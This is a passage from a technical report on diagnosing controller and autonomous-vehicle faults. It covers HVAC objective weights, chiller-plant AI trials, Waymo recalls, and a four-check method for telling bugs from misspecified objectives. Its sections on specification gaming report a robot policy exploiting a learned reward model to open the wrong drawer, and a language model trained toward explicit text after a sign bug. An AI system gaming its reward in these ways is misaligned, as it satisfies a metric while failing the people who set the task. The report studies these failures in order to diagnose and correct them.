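With such a record, investigators can repeat the decision, which is rarely possible with physical equipment. They send the model the same text with one item changed, without connecting it to the equipment. If the model's stated reason for heating was the 18 °C reading, they replace it with 24 °C. If the model still outputs a command to heat, the reading was probably not the real reason. *SlowLab* includes a similar comparison in its test by splitting each run, after a shared first step, into two branches that differ only in the feedback the model receives.

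A language model can produce different output from the same text each time, so investigators should run both versions several times and compare how often each leads to a request for heat. They also need the same model that was running on the day of the fault, but Neubauer and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update models without telling users.

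## Objectives and priorities that produce the wrong action

A controller can read its sensors correctly, predict the plant accurately and send its command to the right valve, and still leave a room cold because a cold room scores better on its objective. No part has failed, so looking for a broken one will not find the cause. The investigator has to examine the objective the designers gave the controller and work out which command scores best on it.

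### How designers build an objective

The core of an objective is a reward, a number for each period of operation that the controller should maximise. (Many engineers instead use a cost, which it should minimise.) A reward is flawed if it leaves out something the designers care about. If a building's reward counts the heat pump's electricity but not the boiler's gas, the controller will shift as much heating as it can to the boiler.

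When a reward combines several quantities, weights determine how to trade them off, such as how much energy the system should use to avoid one unit of discomfort. Constraints are limits that apply regardless of the reward. They can be too loose, too tight or attached to the wrong measurement. For example, a minimum of 19 °C at a thermostat in a sunny corridor does little to keep offices on the north side warm.

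Priorities settle which goal wins when two conflict. A building might put frost protection above comfort, and comfort above saving energy. Cars need priorities too, and Waymo described its remedy for a recall over school buses as a change in what the car prioritises, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US regulator for vehicle safety.)

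A controller can also choose the wrong action because it adds up the reward over too short a period. The chiller-plant agent that Luo and colleagues built looked 15 minutes ahead. Switching off a chiller saves energy within that time, but one constraint kept chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. A decision that looked good for 15 minutes could therefore leave the building short of cooling for much longer. The team stopped using the learned part of the agent to choose how many chillers to run and wrote fixed rules for that instead.

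Even when one of these parts is wrong, the program correctly computes the objective as written and picks the command with the best value.

### A weight that keeps the heating off

Suppose a controller decides once an hour whether to heat a room, and its designers want it to minimise

$$\text{cost} = \text{energy} + w \times \text{discomfort}$$

Heating for an hour uses 3 units of energy and leaves no discomfort, so its penalty is 3. Leaving the heat off uses no energy but causes 2 units of discomfort, so its penalty is $2w$, where $w$ is the weight on discomfort. The controller heats only if $2w$ is greater than 3, that is, if $w$ is above 1.5. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 3 for heating and 2 for not heating, so the controller leaves the heat off. The room stays cold even though the occupants asked for comfort and the heater, valve, sensor and code all work.

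The occupants will probably turn up the thermostat. Suppose one unit of discomfort is one degree below the setpoint for an hour, and an hour of heating warms the room by 2 °C. If the occupants raise the setpoint by 1 °C, the total penalty is $3w$ with the heat off and $3 + w$ with it on, because the heated room is still one degree short. Heating still reduces the discomfort penalty by $2w$, as it did before, so the controller leaves the heat off and the thermostat seems disconnected to the occupants.

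The result changes if the designers count the square of the shortfall, which makes large shortfalls matter more. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty at the original setpoint is 0.5 × 4 = 2 for leaving the heat off and 3 for heating, so the heat stays off. At the higher setpoint, the penalty is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 for leaving the heat off and 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 for heating, so the heat comes on.

A weight can also be right at one hour and wrong at another. Suppose the designers of the first version measure energy use by its cost, and the price of electricity doubles at six in the evening. Heating then costs 6, so $w$ has to be above 3 for the controller to heat the room. A controller with a weight of 2 heats the room in the afternoon and stops at six. Because this happens every evening, a technician may look for a wiring fault, such as a loose connection.

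An operator who suspects the weight can take the readings from the log and compute the cost of the command that the controller chose and of the one he expected. If the expected command costs more, the objective explains the choice. (The valve may be stuck as well, but freeing it won't warm the room.)

Designers can avoid choosing $w$ by making comfort a constraint, so that the controller uses as little energy as possible while keeping the room at 19 °C or above. But if the room starts the morning at 17 °C, no command can meet that limit in the first few minutes, so the designers have to decide in advance what the controller should do then.

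### What surprised the team in the cooling trials

In the chiller-plant trials by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Trane, the reward was the negative of the plant's energy use in each five-minute period. Comfort and safety were included only as constraints, through the 59 limits on commands and another 24 on later measurements such as water temperatures. Luo and colleagues had considered penalties for breaking the second group of limits, but found it very hard to get anyone to give specific penalty values, which correspond to $w$ in the heating example.

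One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In three-month trials, the agent used about 9% less energy than Trane's ordinary rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned those rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, so a trial at the height of summer might have given a smaller figure. Luo and colleagues base their finding of unchanged comfort on the agent keeping to the managers' limits about as often as the ordinary rules did, and they don't report asking the occupants.

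The team discovered the conflicting limits mentioned earlier because the agent produced no command in some cycles. They traced the candidate commands through the software's successive filters, found that none had passed them all, and worked out which limits conflicted. For example, one limit might require a water setpoint of 44 °F or lower, while another lets the setpoint change by at most 1 °F per cycle. If the setpoint is at 46 °F when the first limit comes into force, it can only fall to 45 °F in that cycle, so no command satisfies both limits. Each limit is sensible on its own, and a manager who reviewed them one by one would approve both. People in the building probably noticed nothing, because the ordinary rules took over in those cycles.

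Constraints that were too tight were harder to find, because the agent still produced commands. Such a constraint causes no error message and shows up only as a higher energy bill. The team regularly compared the agent's decisions with those of the ordinary rules. Several times, the rules had produced an action that the agent would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it.

In one case, the supply water could be no warmer than 45 °F, measured in the common pipe. Warmer water takes less energy to make, so the agent tried to keep the water at the limit. A chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor, so a chiller setpoint of 45 °F gave a pipe reading of only 43 °F. The agent set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to 45 °F. An operator who saw only the chiller setpoint would conclude that the agent had exceeded the limit.

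Luo and colleagues list this among the agent's improvements, which is right if the sensor in the pipe was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was at 47 °F and violated the limit, even though the pipe sensor's reading satisfied it. Because a constraint applies to a sensor reading, the optimiser will exploit any error that makes the limit easier to meet.

Other odd behaviour was harmless. The agent often ran the cooling towers, which release the plant's heat outdoors, harder than the ordinary rules did. This gave the chillers colder water, and the plant's total power use tended to be lower, though the behaviour would look wasteful to someone watching only the towers.

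The team also found a problem that looked like a bad objective but came from the agent's predictor. Early versions predicted the same energy use for every command, like some of the building models described earlier. With such a predictor, an agent can't select commands that save energy, however good its objective is.

To detect this, the team wrote a few dozen tests based on what engineers knew about the plant. For example, at a load of about 200 tons (roughly 700 kW of cooling), two chillers use more energy than one, so the forecast should fall when a tester changes two to one. The early models' forecasts did not change. Choosing the inputs for each forecast by hand helped. To teach the model the effect of the condenser pumps, the team also trained it only on data the agent had produced, discarding about ten times as much data recorded under the ordinary rules. The score on these tests became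 the main criterion for deploying a new model, even when the ordinary error got worse. Such a test is also worth running before changing a weight.

Trane's BrainBox AI is a different system from the agent in the trials. According to Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025), it cut energy use by nearly 15% at three of Amazon's grocery warehouses in North America, more than double the target. The companies planned to extend it to more than 30 sites and to begin trials in grocery stores in 2026. The announcement does not give the method behind the 15% or the objective the software optimises, so the figure cannot be compared with the 9% and 13% from the trials.

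### Two robotaxi recalls

A self-driving car has to weigh progress against risk many times a second. Outsiders learn how it does this mainly from the recall reports that manufacturers file when something goes wrong.

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car with no passengers pulled over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix and hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

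- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, which would let a car drive over a plastic bag but not over a brick. If the planner uses it as a weight, a low score works like a small $w$ in the heating example and makes the planner rank hitting the pole above steering round it. The low score could have come from a trained model that misclassified the pole as something flimsy, from a coding error, or from a formula that worked as its designers intended. The filing has only "NR", for "not reported", under "Description of the Cause".

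Waymo added the missing road edges to its map so that it would meet the company's own specifications near poles, which suggests that the old map had departed from them and that this part of the fault was a software bug. Waymo also changed the driving software to respond better to poles, which could mean a new score, a new weight or a corrected line of code. All 672 cars received both updates within about two weeks, so nobody can tell from their later record which update did more to prevent another collision.

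In the second case, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek, as Ferrell (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars.

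The car detected the water but may have underestimated its depth, which would be a learned-model error. Or the code that should have turned the warning into a stop may have failed. A third possibility is that the objective favoured driving on slowly, perhaps because stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind.

An objective can produce this kind of compromise without any other fault. Suppose a planner gives the road a probability $p$ of being impassable. The right speed is 40 mph if the road is passable and zero if it isn't, and the planner penalises the square of the difference between the car's speed $v$ and the right speed. The expected cost is

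$$(1-p)\,(v-40)^2 + p\,v^2$$

which is lowest at $v = 40\,(1-p)$. With a 30% chance that the road is impassable, the car drives at 28 mph. That is needlessly slow for a passable road and disastrous for an impassable one, and the car would stop completely only if it were certain. Nothing in the filing shows that Waymo's planner uses such a formula. It does show that "slowed but did not stop" needs no broken part.

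Waymo's filing leaves the cause field empty. It also omits the depth the car estimated, its speed on entering the water and, most importantly, what the designers wanted the car to do there. Without knowing the intended behaviour, nobody outside the company can tell a bug from a misspecified objective. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) attributes the problem to a "software defect", which fits all three explanations.

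Waymo temporarily restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather information and map changes. According to NHTSA, it placed similar limits on freeway driving in a later recall over construction zones. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

The restrictions failed in Atlanta later that month. Waymo told AJC that the streets had flooded before the authorities issued a flash-flood advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). An AJC journalist spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute trip because her car got stuck three times. Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Stop Diving Into Floods* adds that Waymo relied on National Weather Service alerts to prepare its cars and paused service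 in five cities. Such restrictions can keep cars away from forecast floods, but they don't change what a car does when it meets one.

### Specification gaming

Some faults in an objective appear only after a policy has learned to exploit them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well.

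A different team from the one behind the cooling trials, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, produced a clear example with a robot arm. Its task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a trained model that looks at eight camera images and estimates the probability that the robot has done what the instruction asked. The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of reward:

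| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Actual completion of the task | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with edited images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer as the reward nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures, while training on actual completion, which a simulator can measure directly, hardly changed them. The gap between the two is 14.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 25, so it is fairly clear that Robometer led to more of these failures, but not how many more. There were too few trials to show which reward led to more successes.

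In simulation, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But in most of the failures the arm achieved very little, which made them easy to score low. Against wrong-drawer failures, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Its scores did not favour the wrong drawer, but they were barely better than chance at separating these failures from successes.

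That is enough to make wrong-drawer failures more common. The training method rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the initial policy. In the ideal case, it changes the share of each outcome according to

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}\; e^{\,r/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the outcome's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy back. In simulation, the initial policy opened the right drawer in 17% of attempts, failed by opening the wrong one in 14%, and failed in other ways in 69%. Suppose these outcomes score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5 (all four numbers are invented). The new shares are about 38%, 25% and 37%. Successes have the highest score and grow the most, but wrong-drawer failures also grow, because both take over from the clumsy attempts that score almost nothing.

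A common safeguard, recommended in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to log real measures of the task separately from the training reward, so that engineers notice when the reward rises and the real result does not. This would not have revealed the problem here, because the real success rate rose too. The researchers found it because they counted wrong-drawer failures separately, which requires somebody to have thought of that failure beforehand.

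To fix this, Luo, Xu and colleagues edited the images before Robometer scored them, returning every object not named in the instruction to its original position. An arm that had opened the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing. This removed most of the increase, as the table shows. Such editing is easy in a simulator, where the position of every object is available, but would be harder for a robot that learns in a real kitchen.

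### Why adding constraints is not enough

Simple rules are often the right fix for these problems. The room needs a minimum temperature, the car needs a rule that it must stop at flooded lanes, and the robot needs a rule against touching drawers that nobody mentioned. Limits on commands are easy to check, and the agent in the cooling trials could be guaranteed never to recommend a command outside its 59 limits. In the heating example, a minimum of 19 °C would prevent the cold room more reliably than a better guess at $w$.

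It is difficult to write down enough of these limits. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but could not list all the rules in advance. The managers had never needed such a list, because a person who runs a plant can judge each case as it comes. The 2019 paper *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* describes a similar problem for robots that learn from a program trained to recognise success. A policy can make the program wrongly report success in situations missing from the program's training examples, and only examples of failure from every possible situation would rule this out.

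Even a rule that everyone agrees on can be hard to express. One limit in the cooling trials is easiest to follow in two steps. The first calculates a value $m$ on a sloping line:

$$m = A + (B - A)\,\frac{x - C}{D - C}$$

The second uses $m$ to limit a measured temperature $T$:

$$T \le \min\bigl(E,\; 3 + \max(B,\, \min(A,\, m))\bigr)$$

Some of the other letters are measurements, and the managers chose the values of the rest. With suitable values, the limit falls as $x$ rises. As an illustration, if $x$ is the outdoor temperature and $A = 50$, $B = 44$, $C = 50$, $D = 80$ and $E = 55$, all in °F, the limit is 53 °F when it is 50 °F outside and 47 °F when it is 80 °F outside.

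If somebody enters $A$ and $B$ the wrong way round, the limit stays at 53 °F whatever the weather. On a hot day, the water can be 6 °F warmer than the manager intended, and the software reports no error because 53 is a valid value. Mismatched units can cause similar trouble, and the team found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraints.

Limits on future measurements also depend on the predictor, since a wrong forecast can let a bad command through or block a good one.

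Each new constraint can also conflict with existing ones or with the system's purpose. A robot that may never touch an unnamed object can't move a chair that blocks the drawer. A car that stops at every flooded lane may be safe from the water but still cause trouble. For example, Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars stalled in traffic on flooded streets in November 2026.

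Engineers can catch some of these conflicts before a new limit takes effect by applying it to old records. They count the cycles in which no command would have satisfied every limit, and those in which the ordinary controller issued a command that the new limit forbids. The facility manager can then judge, for each one, whether the old command or the new limit was wrong, which is much easier than producing a complete list of such situations from scratch.

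## Telling a software bug from a misspecified objective

Adding a limit or changing a weight helps only if the objective is wrong. If a bug in the code keeps the heating off, a larger weight on comfort may hide the bug for a while, and the next engineer will have to explain both the bug and the changed weight. Four comparisons, made in a fixed order, distinguish most of the possible causes.

### Four comparisons

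Suppose a room is cold at nine in the morning and the controller has kept a full log. An investigator can run these checks:

1. The hardware check compares the command that the controller issued with the command that the equipment executed. If they differ, a part is faulty or another controller stepped in.
2. The code check compares the issued command with the one that the code should have computed from the same readings. A difference is a software bug.
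3. The prediction check compares the outcome that the controller predicted with the actual one. A difference points to a learned-model error.
4. The objective check compares the score of the actual outcome with the score of the wanted outcome, under the objective as written. If the bad outcome scores better, the objective is wrong.

To put numbers on this, take a controller that can either open the heating valve to 60% at seven o'clock or leave it shut until nine. In a healthy building, the open valve uses 6 units of energy and brings the room to 20 °C. The shut valve uses no energy and leaves the room at 16 °C. The controller minimises

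$$\text{cost} = \text{energy} + w \times (\text{degrees below 20 °C at nine o'clock})$$

With $w$ at 2, heating costs 6 and not heating costs 8, so the valve should open. The room can still be cold for four different reasons:

| Diagnosis | Valve command, issued / executed | Command the code should compute | Room at nine, predicted / actual | Cost of cold room / warm room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed valve | 60% / 0% | 60% | 20 °C / 16 °C | 8 / 6 |
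| Software bug | 0% / 0% | 60% | 16 °C / 16 °C | 8 / 6 |
| Learned-model error | 0% / 0% | 0% | 20 °C / 16 °C | 8 / 6 |
| Misspecified objective | 0% / 0% | 0% | 16 °C / 16 °C | 4 / 6 |

In the second row, the bug could be that the program sorts the two options by cost in the wrong direction and sends the higher-cost one. In the third row, the prediction includes warming from the body heat of an eight o'clock class that has moved to another building. In the last row, the designers chose a weight of 1, so the cold room has a lower cost than the warm one, as in the earlier example of a weight that keeps the heating off.

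The order of the checks matters because an early fault distorts the later comparisons. When the valve jams, the room ends up 4 °C colder than predicted, even though the predictor is perfect. An investigator who started with the prediction check would retrain the predictor unnecessarily.

The last row would show a software bug if the designers had specified a weight of 2 and somebody had typed 1 into the settings. The room, the log and the controller's computed costs would be the same. To tell this bug from a misspecified objective, the investigator has to redo the calculation with the weight from the specification, not the settings file. This gives 60%, so the code check finds the mistake.

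### Where the comparisons can mislead

All four checks rely on the readings in the log. If a thermometer above a photocopier reads 20 °C in a room at 16 °C, the controller leaves the valve shut, the code computes the right command for that reading, and a prediction of 20 °C appears correct. Measuring the room with a second thermometer is therefore a sensible first step.

The prediction check can also miss an error in a learned model, because the log covers only the command that the controller chose. Suppose the model correctly predicts a room temperature of 16 °C with the valve shut, but wrongly predicts 16 °C with the valve open as well. The controller calculates a cost of 8 for keeping the valve shut and 14 for heating, so it keeps the valve shut and the room stays at 16 °C, as predicted. The objective passes its check too, with a cost of 8 for the cold room and 6 for the warm one. When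 the wanted outcome scores better but the controller didn't choose it, the investigator should get the model's prediction for the command that would produce it, then try that command by hand. If the model is right about both commands, a limit may have ruled out the better one, or the search program may have missed it.

One fault can also hide another. A valve that has jammed shut passes the hardware check whenever the command is 0%, so a controller whose bad objective keeps the command at 0% can hide the jam all winter. After each repair, the investigator has to run the checks again, preferably with commands that move every actuator.

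Nobody can work out a trained network's correct command by hand, but an investigator can run the approved version of the network on the logged readings and see whether it gives the same command the system issued. This test finds an outdated version, swapped inputs or a wrong unit, but it can't show whether the network learned the right behaviour. Many learned policies also make no predictions to check.

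Engineers cannot check the code against its intended behaviour if nobody wrote that behaviour down. They can instead compare the software with its previous version or ask the designers what they intended. But designers who know how the incident ended may sincerely remember an intention they never had.

Some systems have no written objective. When a policy is trained by imitation, the recorded commands only imply what the designers want. Suppose such a policy leaves an office cold on Friday afternoons. If the operator in the recordings did the same because the staff worked from home on Fridays, the policy learned correctly from an example that no longer suits the office. If the operator kept the office warm, the policy learned the wrong behaviour. Without an objective to score the command against, the investigator has to compare it with recordings of similar situations.

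### A code change that reversed the reward

A software bug can produce a wrong objective. The clearest case comes from language models and involved no physical equipment. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to write text that people would rate highly. Training maximised

$$R = r - \beta K$$

where $r$ is an estimate of the rating, $K$ measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of $r$.

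On its own, a reversed reward would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Presumably the two reversals cancelled for $K$, like two crossed cables in one loop, and left

$$-(r + \beta K) = -r - \beta K$$

Training therefore kept the model's English fluent while pushing it toward text that would get the lowest possible rating. The researchers had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while the training ran and noticed only after it had finished.

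This was a software bug, because the code departed from its designers' specification. But someone who received only the finished model would find no bug in the program that runs it. The program correctly computes the trained network's output, and the training reward ranks that output highest, so the model passes the code check and fails the objective check. An investigator would find the bug only by also running the code check on the training program.

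After correcting the minus sign, the team still has to retrain any model that learned from it. A controller that recomputes its objective in every cycle, as the chiller-plant agent did, would recover with its next command. So when a building operator finds a wrong sign in a reward, they next need to check whether the policy in use was trained before the correction.

A simple test before training would catch this kind of mistake. An engineer gives the reward code two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way, such as a comfortable room with a low energy bill and a freezing room with a high one, and checks that the better one gets the higher reward.

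### The right reward and the wrong aim

A policy can also learn to pursue the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to play a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the policy still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

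In another game, the reward came from opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped earn the reward. In levels with many keys and few chests, the policy kept collecting keys it could not use.

Goal misgeneralisation does not fit any row of the table. The code runs the policy as it should, and the reward correctly ranks a run that reaches the coin above one that misses it, so the objective passes its check. There may also be no false prediction, since a policy can choose its moves without predicting anything. The fault is that the policy learned the wrong goal, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level.

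Suppose a cleaning robot was rewarded in training for reaching its charger, which was always in the kitchen. When its owner moves the charger to the hall, the robot still drives to the kitchen and waits there until its battery is flat. The owner will suspect the battery or the charging contacts, but can find the real cause by moving the charger again. If the robot still drives to the kitchen, it has learned to go to the kitchen rather than to the charger.

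The reward is already correct here, so changing it would not help. The remedy is to train the policy in situations where the two aims require different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common when they placed the coin at a random position in some training levels.

The policy that switched off the cooling in the Syracuse office on a warm March day had a different problem, since nothing suggests that it was competently optimising for another goal.

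### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

The evidence in Waymo's school bus recall supports both a fault introduced by a software change and a priority that was wrong from the start. American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop and remain stopped.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 that prompted the first investigation. The car, which had nobody in the driver's seat, came out of a side street on the right of the bus and correctly stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

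In recall report 25E084, which NHTSA published, Waymo explained that it had designed its automated driving system (ADS) to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the ADS could calculate that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then pulled away to clear the path.

The feature had existed for some time, but according to Waymo it caused this behaviour only after the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do, and with the new method, the ADS sometimes concluded that it was in the way when it encountered a school bus.

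The first event that Waymo later attributed to the fault also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the arm folded back. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided on a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

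With the hotfix, the ADS no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same update made other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which Waymo does not describe.

### Regression or wrong priority

The dates support calling this a regression, which is a fault that a change introduces into working software. By Waymo's account, the feature did no harm around school buses until the August release, and the trouble began within days of its wide deployment. A school bus that is letting children off isn't trying to get past anyone, so a calculation that the car is blocking it is wrong. This is a learned-model error if the prediction method is a trained model, or a software bug if it is ordinary code that departs from its specification.

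The remedy supports the other diagnosis, that the priority was wrong. Waymo could have gone back to the old prediction method, but it describes changing what the car prioritizes. The report also mentions "another priority vehicle". If a city bus really is waiting behind the car, the prediction is correct and the car must still stay where it is, so better prediction can't fix that case.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose the ADS assigns a penalty of 10 to blocking a priority vehicle and 4 to passing a stopped school bus, and let $p$ be its estimate of the probability that it is blocking a priority vehicle. The expected penalty is $10p$ for staying and 4 for leaving, so the car leaves whenever $p$ is above 0.4. If the old method typically gives 0.1 for a stopped school bus, the expected penalty for staying is 1 and the car waits. If the new method gives 0.6,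 the expected penalty for staying rises to 6 and the car pulls away. Waymo's software may work without any such penalties.

Either going back to the old method or raising the penalty for passing the bus to more than 10 would stop this. The change in August set off the behaviour only because the penalties were already in the wrong order. Raising the penalty is the better repair because the car would then stay even when $p$ is 1. With the old method and the old penalties, it would still leave the next time something pushed $p$ above 0.4. On Waymo's own account, then, the priority was the right thing to repair.

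It is harder to say whether that priority was a misspecified objective. If Waymo's specification already put staying stopped first, the fault was a bug, because the code departed from the specification. If the specification didn't rank the duties, or ranked them wrongly, the objective was wrong. The cause field in the recall report is empty. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to explain when a car may proceed past a stopped school bus and why Waymo thinks this complies with the law. Waymo's answer would help to show which it was. NHTSA also demanded video of each incident next to the car's planned path and the predicted movements of other road users. With those, an investigator could run the prediction check on the school-bus cases.

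Some of the evidence fits neither account. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) says that Atlanta's public schools reported six cases "since May". If the first happened in May, it came three months before the release that Waymo blames, so at least one car passed a bus for some other reason.

### After the hotfix

The cars kept passing school buses. In FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the police chief of the Austin school district describes a video from 1 December in which a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. The district had also reported five cases in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. These five are weaker evidence because the district's letter is dated 20 November, only three days after the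 rollout ended, so some of the cars may still have had the old software.

A week after the rollout, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested. Waymo kept its cars on the road. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update had made them better than human drivers in this situation.

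The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a car that slowed but apparently never stopped while an adult and a child crossed in front of it on 19 December. Waymo told the newspaper that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns, which suggests that its engineers were also considering whether the cars recognised the flashing lights reliably. Failing to recognise the lights is a learned-model error, and it would cause a car to pass the bus even if its objective were correctly specified.

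By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The best-documented violation has yet another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

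On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus, which had its red lights on and both stop arms out. The car sent a question to remote assistance, where people advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and nobody crashed.

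The hardware and code checks would probably find no fault, since the car presumably responded to the "No" as programmed. The answer was a false input, like the reading from the thermometer above the photocopier. Training the agents better would reduce such errors, but the investigator should also look at the rule that let one mistaken answer move a car that had stopped correctly. Waymo could, for example, require a second person to confirm the answer whenever the cameras show anything that might be a flashing red light. If Waymo deliberately gave the agent the final decision, that rule is part of the objective, and it may need to change.

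The NTSB is also investigating a 25 March incident in which another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. NHTSA said it opened this one because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

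Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. EcoloAuto's French-language report, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and supports further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that its maker can keep updating.

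The fix could have worked even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the hotfix, while the period since then includes most of a school year. If the cars passed ten stopped school buses a month before the fix and three a month afterwards, two months at the old rate would give 20 incidents and nine school months at the new rate would give 27, even though the fix had cut the monthly rate by 70%. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, NHTSA has marked the actual totals as confidential. NHTSA did ask Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which is the figure it needs to calculate a rate.

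Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because an incident leads to a citation only if there is a camera or witness and an officer acts on the evidence. Schools were also closed for part of that time. Still, Austin's school police had issued citations readily in the autumn of 2025, and if they were still doing so in 2026, months without one would suggest a real improvement.

If the August release or the priority had been the only cause, the hotfix should have ended the incidents. They continued, so either the hotfix was incomplete or the cars had at least one more fault. The remote agent's mistake is confirmed as another cause, and unreliable recognition of the lights is a plausible one. An investigator therefore has to run the four checks on each incident separately, using the software version the car was running that day, which NHTSA also asked for.

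### Two safety standards

The car industry divides hazards in a similar way. ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that keeps the brake computer from braking.

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera for automatic emergency braking may work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard distinguishes between a specification that leaves something out and a system that can't perform well enough in some conditions. In this report's terms, the first includes a misspecified objective and the second includes many learned-model errors. ISO 26262 covers most faults found by the hardware check or the code check.

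Engineers following ISO 26262 try to keep faults out of the design, detect the ones that occur and bring the car to a safe state. Under ISO 21448, they search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour in a fully working car. A stopped school bus with a city bus waiting behind the car would be such a condition. Testing every part of the car against its specification would not reveal the danger if the specification ranked the car's duties toward the two buses wrongly.

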